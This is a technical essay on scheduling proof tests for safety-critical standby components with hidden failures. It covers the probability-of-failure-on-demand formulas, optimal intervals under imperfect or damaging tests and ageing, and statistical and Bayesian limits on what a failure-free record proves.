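# Adaptive test and inspection schedules for safety-critical components with hidden failures

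## Hidden failures and the tests that reveal them

Many safety devices spend almost all their working lives idle. An emergency shutdown valve on a gas pipeline may stay open for years until an emergency requires it to close. A protective relay on the electricity grid trips a circuit breaker only when a fault occurs, and an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant starts only when the plant loses its normal power supply. If the valve seizes open, gas flows as before and the operators see nothing unusual. Engineers call a failure hidden if it shows only when someone tests the component or an emergency calls for it. Operators therefore test standby equipment on a schedule and must decide how long to wait between tests. An adaptive schedule sets the next interval from the results of earlier tests, usually making it longer after good results and shorter after bad ones.

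When a pump that runs all day stops, the pressure drops, a gauge moves and somebody goes to look. Mankamo (1993), in *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants*, a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that instruments or process symptoms usually reveal the failure of an operating component directly, while only a test or a real emergency reveals the failure of a standby one. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls failures that are revealed directly "self-annunciating". Active components can also have hidden failures. A fire detector in an aircraft engine is active whenever the engine runs, but the crew can't tell a dead detector from a working one when there is no fire.

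Hidden failures are not rare. British rules require offshore operators to report every failure of a riser emergency shutdown valve, which closes off the pipe between the seabed and the platform, whether the failure is found in a test or in an emergency. *How to ensure critical element dependability?*, published by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, cites a government laboratory's study that found about 180 such failures in the seven years to March 2014. Reporting was sparse until mid-2009, so most of the 180 fall in the last four or five years of the period.

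### Demands, proof tests and what they can find

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a storage tank filled by an ordinary control system. If that system fails, perhaps because a valve opens when it should not, the tank may overflow, and a separate safety system with its own level transmitter, logic unit and valve has to prevent this. The control system's failure is a demand, an event that requires the safety component to work. Demands on such a system come less than once a year, so a fault in the level transmitter can easily remain hidden for months.

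*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a "safe" failure as one that may shut the plant down unnecessarily, which everybody notices. A dangerous failure may stop the safety system from acting when the plant needs it. Built-in diagnostics catch some dangerous failures. The rest are called dangerous undetected failures, and L in the formulas below is their rate per hour.

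A proof test is a planned test or inspection meant to reveal hidden failures; nuclear plants call it a surveillance test. A technician closes the shutdown valve and checks that it seals, or starts the diesel generator and connects it to a load. In the trade magazine Engineer Live, Matthew Morton describes a hidden failure in which a switch that should detect a dangerously low level in a tank has stuck above that level. The test interval is the time or amount of use between proof tests. Mankamo describes diesel generators at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, that had a test interval of one week.

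No test finds every failure. HSE points out that testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder destroys it, that technicians cannot do some tests in the usual way while the plant is running, and that other tests would expose them to high pressure or toxic material. The test coverage of a proof test is the share of possible dangerous failures it can reveal.

### The average probability of failure on demand

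Take a valve that has just passed a perfect test. The chance that it is in a failed state is zero at that moment. It then climbs, because every hour brings the same small chance L of a hidden failure. After t hours the chance that the valve has failed is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−Lt),

which is very nearly Lt as long as Lt is small. The climb is therefore close to a straight line, from zero just after one test to LT just before the next, where T is the test interval. The next test, with a repair if the valve needs one, brings the chance back to zero and the climb begins again, so that a graph of it over several years looks like the teeth of a saw. A demand can come at any point in the interval, and what matters is the average height of the line:

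PFD = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ Lt dt = LT/2.

This average is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand derive it this way, and HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes the same expression from the standard BS EN 61508. A simpler derivation gives the same result. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between tests, so, as Mankamo notes, a component found to have failed has been down for half the interval on average. Multiplying the probability that it fails during the interval, LT, by one half gives LT/2.

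Lundteigen and Rausand use a component with L equal to 2 failures per million hours, or about one failure in 57 years on standby. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours, LT is 0.0175 and the PFD is 0.0088, or about 0.9 percent. They also interpret the PFD as the fraction of time the component is out of action, here about 77 hours a year. That figure is an average over many years. In most years the component works throughout, but in roughly one year out of 57 it fails and stays failed for about six months on average while the plant keeps running.

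If the owner tests every two years instead, T doubles to 17,520 hours and the PFD doubles to about 1.75 percent. (The full exponential gives 0.87 percent for the yearly test and 1.73 percent for the two-yearly one, so the linear approximation loses very little accuracy.) If the control system on the tank fails once in ten years, an overfill with no working protection should happen about once in 1,140 years with the yearly test and once in 570 years with the two-yearly one.

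The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, the test finds every dangerous failure, the repair leaves the component as good as new, and testing and repair take little time compared with the interval. HSE restricts the formula to equipment that faces at most one demand a year and no more than two demands per test interval. A safety valve deep in a subsea well does not meet the condition on repair time, because the operator may have to hire a rig to replace it. Lundteigen and Rausand put its failure rate at 8 per million hours, with a test every six months and a repair that takes a month. By the basic formula, hidden failures make the valve unavailable 1.75 percent of the time, and the month of repair adds about 0.6 percentage points. Time under repair does not carry quite the same risk as time with a hidden failure, because an operator who knows that the valve is out of action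 can shut in the well.

Plants often install several components to do one job. For example, a plant may have three pressure transmitters, any two of which can trip it. Such a group fails only when two transmitters have failed, and if they failed independently its PFD would be about (LT)². For a failure rate of 1 per million hours and a yearly test, that is less than one in ten thousand. The main weakness is common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, as when a technician calibrates all three transmitters against the same faulty gauge. Lundteigen and Rausand assume that one failure in ten has a common cause. The PFD then rises to about 0.05 percent, and common-cause failures account for some 87 percent of it. Redundancy still makes the PFD much lower than it would be for a single transmitter, but testing every two years instead of every year would roughly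 double it, to about 0.11 percent.

### What goes into the record

Each test also adds a result to the component's record, and for reliable equipment almost every result is a pass. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that their component, which has a failure rate of 2 per million hours and is tested yearly, will pass about 56 tests on average before it fails one. An engineer who looks after a single valve of this type will probably never see it fail during their career, but an installation with 25 of them will have a failure about every two years on average.

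A clean record is a history of tests or use in which nobody has found a failure. A reliable valve normally has one, but a poor valve can too. A valve with a failure rate ten times higher would still pass ten yearly tests in a row about one time in six.

A clean record can also result from how people carry out the test, if they clean, adjust or repair the component first. The component's state before that work is its as-found condition. For example, water can condense in the pipe that supplies steam to a turbine, and staff may drain it before they test the turbine. In a real emergency, nobody would drain the pipe first. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permits the draining under proper controls, but if an unacceptable amount of water comes out, the plant has to evaluate whether the turbine would have worked in its as-found condition. The process industry's standard,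 IEC 61511, calls for test records that give both the as-found condition and the condition after the technician has finished, according to Instrumentation Tools' online tutorial *What is Proof Testing*.

Real demands also add to the record, but they may not test every part of a component. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the continent's power grid. NERC's *Supplementary Reference and FAQ* (2023), a non-binding companion to a draft revision of its standard on relay testing, gives the example of an old electromechanical relay that trips correctly during a fault. The trip proves that the contact and the path to the breaker work, but not that the relay is calibrated correctly, so the owner may restart the test clock only for the parts that the event exercised.

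### Three ways to set the interval

NERC distinguishes three approaches. The simplest is time-based maintenance, which sets intervals in advance from past experience or the manufacturer's advice, regardless of what the previous test found. In one of NERC's worked examples, a substation owner inspects the battery's electrolyte level every four months, checks every six years that each trip coil can operate its breaker, and verifies the settings of a microprocessor relay every twelve years.

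Under performance-based maintenance, the owner lengthens or shortens the interval based on the component's failure record. A single relay fails too rarely to provide enough data, so the owner pools similar components into a population large enough for statistics and counts the failures across it. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis* aimed to do something similar for reactors, using field failure data to adjust the interval so that a safety system would meet its availability goal throughout the plant's life.

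The Forsmark plant tested each of the four diesel generators on its two older units every week, connecting the generator to a load in every fourth test. The operating staff came to think that the plain start tests were too frequent and asked for a study. Mankamo reports that analysts reviewed operating experience from 1981 to 1987 and proposed testing every two weeks, with a load in every second test. This would have kept the load tests at one every four weeks and reduced only the number of start tests, which are less thorough. When Mankamo wrote, the plant was trying the schedule on one generator before the authority made its decision.

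The remaining approach, condition-based maintenance, relies on measuring the component's present state. A modern relay can check its own processor, memory and input signals while in service, and raise an alarm when a check fails. NERC counts a component as monitored only if the alarm arrives within 24 hours at a location from which someone can start a repair. For the parts that the checks cover, the effective test interval falls to minutes or seconds, so a failure there does not stay hidden for long. Other parts, which can include the output contacts that send the trip signal, may have no self-check and still need manual testing. Inspection can serve the same purpose for mechanical parts. For example, a mechanic who finds a turbine blade loose in its mount can take the engine out of service before the blade breaks away.

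Owners can mix these methods. NERC's *Standard PRC-005-6* requires them to state whether they use time-based maintenance, performance-based maintenance or a combination.

Adjusting the test interval to the record creates a problem that a fixed calendar avoids, because the tests that keep the risk down also supply the record. An owner who tests less often after a clean record raises the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and also delays any evidence that the decision was a mistake. There are good reasons to want fewer tests, including the damage that testing itself can do. But one justification Mankamo lists that a plant can offer for a change is that a test "has detected few or no failures", which could equally result from a weak test or a short history.

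How much information the owner loses by testing less often depends on how the component fails. If failures build up with time on standby, as the formula assumes, 25 of Lundteigen and Rausand's components will show about four failures in a decade under either a yearly or a two-yearly test, because a failed component stays failed until somebody finds it. The two-yearly tests will reveal those failures later, however. If, just after a test, a bad batch of seals raised the failure rate tenfold, the next yearly test would probably reveal about four failed components out of 25, instead of the usual one or none. On the two-yearly schedule, the owner would wait twice as long to discover the problem, and the average PFD in the meantime would be about 16 percent instead of 8.

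Other failures occur when a component is started, as when a diesel engine turns over but does not fire. Each test for such a failure is a single trial, so halving the number of tests halves the evidence. Mankamo splits a component's unavailability into a part that grows with time and a part that does not, but notes that the split is usually not clearly known. An owner considering a longer test interval may therefore be unable to predict how much information they would lose.

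## Calculating the test interval when failure behaviour is known

The owner of a new component has to choose its first test interval without a record, but can calculate the interval if they know how the component fails. The basic formula, PFD = LT/2, always gives a lower PFD for a shorter interval. In practice, though, a test takes time, misses some failures and may wear the component out, and components also age. Each of these effects changes the best interval.

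### Time out of service

Technicians often have to take a component out of service to test it, and an emergency may occur while they are at work. If each test takes d hours, the component spends about d/T of its time under test. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the NRC, add this to the time lost to hidden failures:

unavailability = LT/2 + d/T.

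As the interval gets longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its slope, L/2 − d/T², is zero, which gives

T = √(2d/L).

At the best test interval, hidden failures and testing contribute equally to unavailability. For a component with a failure rate of 10 per million hours and a two-hour test, this interval is about 630 hours, or 26 days, and the component is unavailable 0.63 percent of the time. Weekly tests would double the unavailability to about 1.3 percent, and yearly tests would raise it to 4.4 percent.

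The test interval does not need to be exact, because one twice or half as long as the best interval raises unavailability by only 25 percent. Lofgren and colleagues use this to deal with uncertain failure rates. In their example, a test takes four hours and the best estimate of the failure rate L is 3 per million hours, but the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 10. The best estimate gives an interval of 1,633 hours, and the two extremes give 2,828 and 894 hours. If the owner tests every 1,633 hours and the true rate is 10 per million hours, unavailability is less than 20 percent above the lowest achievable.

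A rough estimate of L is therefore good enough to start with, and the failure record of similar components can improve it later. Because of the square root, the interval then changes only modestly. If the true failure rate turns out to be a quarter of the estimate, the best interval doubles.

The value of d depends partly on the design. If operators can return the component to service in the middle of a test, Lofgren and colleagues multiply d by the chance that they fail to do so. If that chance is one in ten, the two-hour test counts as 0.2 hours and the best interval falls from 630 hours to 200.

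A test can also disturb the plant. *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, by Kim, Martorell and colleagues, examined the valves that shut off the main steam lines of a boiling water reactor. A mistake during the test can close a valve and force the reactor to shut down, and every forced shutdown carries a small risk of a more serious accident. The study used a year of event reports from 30 reactors to estimate how often tests caused shutdowns. At test intervals shorter than 54 days, the risk from these shutdowns exceeded the remaining risk from hidden valve failures.

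The plants normally tested these valves every 91 days. Kim and colleagues calculated that testing every 150 days would raise the combined risk of core damage from 7.0 to 9.6 in ten million per reactor-year. They considered this increase marginal, although it is 38 percent. They advised against using such a calculation to more than about double an interval. Their model assumes that the chance of a mistake in each test stays the same, but operators who perform a test less often are more likely to make one.

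### Failures that the test cannot find

If a test cannot reveal a certain kind of failure, repeating it more often does not help. The failure stays hidden until a demand occurs or an overhaul renews the component. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, therefore split the PFD into two parts. If c is the test coverage and S is the time between overhauls, or the whole service life if there are none, then

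PFD = cLT/2 + (1 − c)LS/2.

For a component with a failure rate of 2 per million hours, a yearly test with 90 percent coverage and a service life of 20 years, failures that the test can detect contribute about 0.8 percent to average unavailability, and those it cannot detect contribute about 1.8 percent. The total is nearly three times the 0.9 percent that a perfect test would give, even though the test misses only one failure in ten. At the end of the 20 years, the chance that an undetectable failure is present is about 3.5 percent.

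Testing this component twice a year instead of once reduces the total PFD from about 2.5 to 2.1 percent. A better yearly test with 95 percent coverage would reduce it to 1.7 percent. Testing only every two years with the current test would raise it to 3.3 percent, about a third more, whereas the same change would double the PFD if the test were perfect. Testing less often therefore appears to matter less when the test is weaker.

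HSE gives an example of a shutdown valve that the operator can close fully only when the whole plant stops, once every four years. While the plant is running, the operator can do a partial stroke test, which moves the valve a short way to show that it is not stuck. On HSE's illustrative figures, full tests alone give a PFD of 3.2 percent, and adding quarterly partial tests reduces it to 1.5 percent. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4 percent, because they would not reveal a valve that moves freely but fails to seal.

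Rausand and Lundteigen point out that owners add partial tests either to improve safety or to save money by doing fewer full tests. On HSE's figures, an owner could lengthen the interval between full tests from four years to almost nine and still calculate a PFD of 3.2 percent. But if the partial test did not detect sticking, the actual PFD would be about 4.9 percent. HSE also warns that demands should be much rarer than full tests, so that a test is likely to reveal a failure before the component is needed in an emergency.

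Some equipment needs several kinds of test, each with its own interval. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well that can seal it if oil or gas surges up. In *Optimizing the testing policy for the Blowout Preventer*, Colombo (2022) gives an example with three tests. Every 21 days the crew checks that the preventer operates, every 56 days they test it at about 96 percent of the highest pressure expected in the well, and every 168 days they test it at the full expected pressure. The failures each test is meant to find contribute 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07 percentage points to the PFD, which totals about 0.5 percent.

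The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of coverage. To estimate coverage, Rausand and Lundteigen list the ways the component can fail dangerously, multiply each one's share of failures by the chance that the test reveals it, and add the results. Failure databases can supply the shares, but engineers usually have to judge the chance of revealing each failure because it depends on the design of the component and the test. Estimates can differ widely. In the sources that Colombo compares, the share of blowout preventer failures that a simple operating check can find ranges from 57 to 85 percent.

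Passed tests cannot correct the estimate, because a component with a failure the test cannot detect also passes. The owner needs evidence from real demands, more thorough tests or components taken apart at overhaul.

Test coverage also differs from detection probability, the chance that an inspection finds a defect that is present. A test with 90 percent coverage misses the same tenth of failures every time, whereas a test with a 90 percent detection probability may miss any failure once but will probably find it next time. If each test is an independent attempt, the PFD in the 20-year example is 1.1 percent instead of 2.5 percent. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives a method for calculating the best schedule when tests take time and can miss failures. To use such a model, an owner needs to know whether repeating the test gives a new chance of finding the failure.

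### Ageing

If the failure rate is constant, an old component that has just passed a perfect test is no more likely to fail in the next month than a new one, so the best test interval stays the same throughout its life. But the failure rate of many mechanical parts rises with age, for example because seals harden and metal corrodes.

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) worked out the best checking times for a component whose failure pattern is known. Nakagawa, in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of a textbook on maintenance theory, explains their method. Let F(t) be the chance that the component has failed by age t, and f(t) the rate at which that chance is rising. Let r be the cost of one check divided by the cost of leaving a failure undetected for an hour. If the checks take place at ages t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the best schedule satisfies

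tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = [F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)] / f(tₙ) − r.

The equation comes from weighing the effects of delaying one check by an hour. Any failure since the previous check would stay hidden an hour longer. But this check, rather than the next one, would find any failure during the extra hour, which would save a whole interval of hidden failure and the cost of another check. On the best schedule, the loss and the gain are equal.

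The equation gives each interval from the one before, but the owner has to find the first interval by trial and error. If the first interval is too long, some later intervals come out longer than the ones before them, and if it is too short, some come out negative.

In Nakagawa's example, the failure rate rises in proportion to age, 63 percent of components fail within 500 hours, and r is 10 hours. The first check comes at 206 hours, and the next four at 308, 392, 468 and 537. The intervals shrink from 206 hours to 102, 85, 75 and 69, and the tenth interval is 53 hours.

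Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a simpler approximation by treating the checks as so frequent that they form a continuous flow. Nakagawa shows that this makes the interval at any age about √(2r/h), where h is the failure rate at that age. This is the formula of Lofgren and colleagues with r in place of the test time d. If the failure rate quadruples with age, the interval should halve.

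On such a schedule, the interval gets shorter after every pass. The calculation assumes the ageing pattern is known, so a pass shows only that the component has survived to an age when it is more likely to fail. Lengthening the interval would make sense if the failure rate fell with age, as it can when manufacturing defects cause most early failures. It could also make sense if the passes were good evidence that the owner had overestimated the failure rate.

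The records of many similar components can show how the failure rate changes with age, but only up to the age of the oldest ones. If no valve in the fleet is more than 12 years old, the owner needs laboratory tests or knowledge of the materials to predict the failure rate at 15 years.

### The warning period

Some components develop a detectable defect before they fail. A crack in a steel rail, for example, may be large enough for an inspector to find long before the rail breaks. The warning period is the time, or amount of use, between a defect becoming detectable and the component failing. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it happens during this period, so inspections must be no further apart than the warning period.

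Suppose a part develops a defect once in 100 years on average, the warning period is one year, and inspections never miss a defect. Yearly inspections will prevent every failure. With inspections every two years, half of the defects will appear and cause a failure between inspections, so the part will fail about once in 200 years. With inspections every four years, it will fail about once in 133 years, which is not much better than once in 100 years with no inspections.

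Inspections miss some defects, so owners usually need more than one within the warning period. If each inspection has a 70 percent chance of finding a defect and the misses are independent, one inspection misses 30 percent of defects, while three together miss less than 3 percent. Owners also have to plan for the shortest likely warning period, because an interval based on the average would be too long for the fastest-growing defects.

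More inspections also produce more false alarms. *Optimal scheduling of inspections* describes a model for balancing the costs of inspections, false alarms and failures when a condition worsens before becoming catastrophic. The model suits medical screening, and the paper applies it to breast cancer.

A clean inspection record does not justify assuming a longer warning period. Years of inspections without a defect are evidence that defects seldom start, but not of how fast one would grow. The owner might reasonably conclude from such a record that the part is safe enough without inspections, but not that an inspection every four years would protect it.

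To estimate the warning period, engineers need to know the part's material, the loads on the part and the smallest defect the inspection can find. Inspection records also help once inspectors have measured the same defects more than once, because the measurements show how fast the defects grew.

### Tests that cause damage

Tests can also damage the component. Butler (1979), in *A Hazardous-Inspection Model*, considers a device that becomes impaired before it fails. Only an inspection can reveal the impairment, and the owner can then act to prolong the device's life. But inspecting a healthy device may itself impair it. An inspection is therefore worthwhile only if the device is likely enough to be impaired already, and a device that has just passed an inspection probably is not. Butler found that the policy with the longest expected life generally takes one of two forms, depending on the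 model's parameters.

In other models, damage builds up from one test to the next. In Wattanapanom and Shaw's model (*Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection*, 1979), every test raises the failure rate for the rest of the component's life. Kim and colleagues' model of nuclear plant equipment also includes ageing and the chance that a component fails as it starts.

Kim and colleagues applied their model to emergency diesel generators, comparing the risk from the wear that tests cause with the risk from the failures that tests find. After an overhaul, monthly tests were worthwhile for the first 61 tests, or about five years, and quarterly tests for the first 111, or about 28 years. At the point where each schedule stopped being worthwhile, the total risk was about three times higher with quarterly tests, so the longer period does not mean that quarterly testing is safer. They warn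 that they estimated the wear from studies of several different generators, and that an owner would need figures for the particular machine.

US rules require blowout preventers, for example, to undergo a pressure test at least every 14 days while on the well, but the industry's standard allows 21 days, according to BSEE (2023), a research report for the US offshore safety regulator. Colombo, who advises the oil company Petrobras on reliability, reports that moving from 21 to 28 days raises the calculated PFD of three safety functions by 36 to 43 percent, though all three remain below 1 percent. The model does not yet include damage from pressure tests, so these figures may overstate the harm from testing less often.

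In *Optimal Scheduling of Tests of Safety Systems, Considering Test-Induced Degradation*, Hafver, Oliveira and Pedersen ask whether companies test blowout preventers too much. They compare equal intervals with a schedule that starts with long intervals and shortens them as damage builds up. For the same number of tests, the shortening schedule gives a lower average probability of failure on demand (PFD). With equal intervals, extra tests may eventually raise the PFD, but on the best shortening schedule every extra test lowers it. They call their schedule adaptive, although its intervals depend on the expected damage, not on the results of earlier tests.

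Suppose that a component has 33 months between overhauls, divided into three intervals by two tests, and that its failure rate doubles after the first test and reaches three times the original after the second. The expected time in a failed state during each interval is proportional to the failure rate times the square of the interval's length. For a fixed number of tests, the total is lowest when each interval is inversely proportional to its failure rate, which gives intervals of 18, 9 and 6 months. The average PFD is then 18 percent lower than with three equal intervals of 11 months.

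Suppose the owner lengthens the interval after each pass, using the same three intervals in the opposite order (6, 9 and 18 months). The average PFD is then 61 percent higher than with equal intervals and almost double the lowest value, because the longest interval comes when the component is most worn. The component may still pass both tests, in which case the owner might see no reason to change the schedule.

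The model shows only that, for a given number of tests, the intervals should get shorter as damage from the tests builds up. An owner who learns that tests cause damage may therefore still be right to do fewer of them.

*Availability Improvement of Standby Safety Component Based on Online Status Monitoring* (Shin, Kang and Jung, 2016) calculates test schedules for a motor-operated valve in a nuclear plant. The best equal interval was 55 days, which left the valve unavailable 1.51 percent of the time over a 20-year life. Starting with an interval of 120 days and making each later one 1.6 percent shorter than the last reduced unavailability to 1.20 percent. Both figures are for a valve that is also partly monitored by sensors.

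This schedule would be hard to follow in practice. It requires about 225 tests over the 20 years, compared with about 130 at the fixed interval, and by the end the tests are about three days apart. A plant would probably overhaul or replace the valve long before then.

The damage is also difficult to measure. Shin and colleagues note that failure databases do not usually give how much wear each test causes, so they had to estimate it indirectly. Srivastav, de Azevedo Vale and colleagues add in *Optimization of periodic inspection time of sis* that current standards do not deal well with test damage, because the usual formulas assume a constant failure rate.

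An ordinary failure record, even a long one, may not be enough to separate the effects of age and testing. When a plant tests all its valves every month, the oldest valves have also had the most tests, so the record cannot separate the two effects. To do that, the owner needs similar valves with different test intervals, or laboratory trials in which engineers operate a valve many times within a few weeks.

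## What a record without failures proves

The calculations so far took the failure rate L as known. In practice the owner has to estimate it, often from a record that contains no failures. Such a record is evidence against high values of L, because a component with a high failure rate would probably have failed by now, but it cannot show that L is zero.

If L is constant, the chance of getting through H hours without a failure is e^(−LH). This chance is 5 percent when LH equals 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

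L < 3/H.

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one record in 20 would be free of failures. The same rule works for separate trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the side effects of medical treatments, gives the upper limit as 3/n when none of n patients has had the side effect.

For hidden failures, H runs only up to the last proof test, since the component may have failed after it. For a single valve that has passed ten yearly tests, H is 87,600 hours and the bound is 34 failures per million hours. That is 17 times the rate Lundteigen and Rausand assume for their component. With yearly tests, the valve's PFD could be as high as 15 percent. Twenty-five valves with the same record have 2.19 million hours in total, which lowers the bound on the failure rate to 1.4 per million hours and the bound on the PFD to 0.6 percent.

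The test interval cancels out of this calculation. After m clean tests at interval T, H is mT, so the bound on the PFD, LT/2, is 3/(2m). An owner therefore needs 150 clean tests to support a PFD of 1 percent, and 1,500 to support 0.1 percent, whether the tests are monthly or yearly. If the owner then doubles the interval, the bound from the same record doubles too.

### Very low failure rates

Showing that a failure rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, which is 342 years for one component or about four months for a thousand. Civil aviation requires a much lower rate for its most critical systems, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that would take a thousand aircraft 342 years of continuous flying. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers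 a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. With ten copies on test day and night, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

The aviation requirement is not absurd, however. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can confirm by testing a system before it enters service that it meets the requirement.

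Self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers have about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe. According to Strigini (2021), that would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

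The plant can instead be designed so that it does not depend on such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which an operator could not assume a PFD lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Completing 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would be enough to support that figure, and separate safety systems would have to provide the remaining protection.

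### Adding earlier evidence

An owner usually knows something about a component before it enters service, for example how similar components have performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference combines this earlier knowledge, called the prior, with the new record. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, describes the uncertain failure rate with a gamma distribution. Its two parameters work like an imaginary earlier record of a failures in b hours, and the update takes only addition and division:

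1. Choose a and b so that a/b is the best estimate of the failure rate before any new data. Larger numbers express a firmer belief.
2. Add the observed failures to a, and the observed hours H to b.
3. Divide the first total by the second. For a clean record, nothing is added to a, so the new estimate is a/(b + H).

Suppose an industry database lists a failure rate of 2 per million hours, and an owner gives this the weight of one failure in 500,000 hours. Ten years without a failure on a single valve lower the estimate only to 1.7 per million hours, while the same record on 25 valves lowers it to 0.37. A second owner, who trusts the database more and gives it the weight of ten failures in 5 million hours, would get an estimate of 1.4 from the same 25 records, nearly four times the first owner's.

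Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor with no earlier knowledge should conclude. Setting a and b close to zero seems natural, but with no failures on record the result is not a usable probability distribution. They instead treated every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. Each rate then gets a weight in proportion to e^(−LH), its chance of producing the clean record. These weights add up to 1/H, so the probability density is He^(−LH). The chance of running for another t hours without a failure is e^(−Lt), averaged over all the possible rates:

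∫₀^∞ e^(−Lt) × He^(−LH) dL = H/(H + t).

If t equals H, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for 1,000 more without one. For a 95 percent chance, t can be no more than H/19, which is just over six months after ten years without a failure.

As Littlewood and Strigini admit, this prior is unrealistic. It makes a rate between one and two failures per hour as likely as a rate between zero and one, which is implausible for a safety valve. A different vague prior, equivalent to having already seen half a failure in almost no operating time, raises the chance of running as long again without failure from 50 to 71 percent. But the chance of running 100 times as long without failure is 1 percent under the first prior and still only 10 percent under the second.

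A strong conclusion from a short record therefore has to come mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and an assessor who wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed before the test that the chance was already 46 percent with one gamma prior, or 49.9 percent with another.

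A manufacturer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next design. If a company's last ten designs all met their reliability requirements, and the assessor knows nothing else about its methods, the chance that the next one will also do so is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new design is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

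### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but few assessors could defend its exact shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that good evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to make a cautious estimate when an expert is not certain of a claim. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which the expert is 90 percent sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million. If the expert is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 100. The cautious estimate is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10 percent chance that the expert is wrong. Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim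 that would hold even if the main one failed. If a separate argument showed that the chance was at most one in 10,000 in any case, the cautious estimate would fall to about one in 100,000.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply the method to a clean record. In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, and so will never fail. The assessor says nothing about how bad the system might be otherwise. Suppose that a faulty system would fail on each demand with probability q. After n demands without a failure, the chance of getting through m more is

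[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The method uses whichever q makes this smallest. A serious fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a very slight one would probably not cause a failure in the next m demands, so the worst case lies in between. If P is 90 percent and m equals n, the worst case is a fault that had about an even chance of causing a failure already. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues proved for a related problem that the worst prior has this form, with all the probability on two values.

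The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past use. Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P must be to reach a given level of confidence:

| Future use, as a multiple of the clean record | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
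| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Even if P, the assessor's prior probability that the system is free of faults, is 50 percent, the chance of running as long again without failure is at least 83 percent, compared with 50 percent under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior. The extra confidence comes from the belief that the system may have no faults. The clean record raises confidence most when the next period is short. For a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor's initial confidence must be almost as high as the confidence they want to reach.

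The method therefore suits decisions made in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes an aircraft type that may have made only about 1,000 test flights before certification, although the fleet may eventually make 100 million flights or more. The test flights cannot support confidence in all of those flights, but they may support confidence in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. The record from those six months then adds to the evidence for the next six.

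A growing fleet sooner reaches the amount of future use that its record supports. If a fleet of constant size has run for a year and the record supports five times as much future use, that confidence lasts five more years. But if new vehicles join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that the same confidence lasts only 1.45 more years.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of failure per demand stays constant, the demands are independent, and future demands resemble past ones. A single failure would prove that the system has a fault, and this version of the method would then provide no confidence.

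For a mechanical part, the first assumption is usually wrong, because a valve that can rust will fail eventually. Bishop and colleagues instead have the assessor give a probability that the chance of failure is below some small limit, rather than zero. This makes little difference over a short period but becomes too pessimistic over a long one, because the calculation always treats the chance of failure as at least the limit. With a limit of one in 1,000, even a billion demands without a failure would not bring the estimate below one in 1,000. The assessor would need other evidence to lower the limit.

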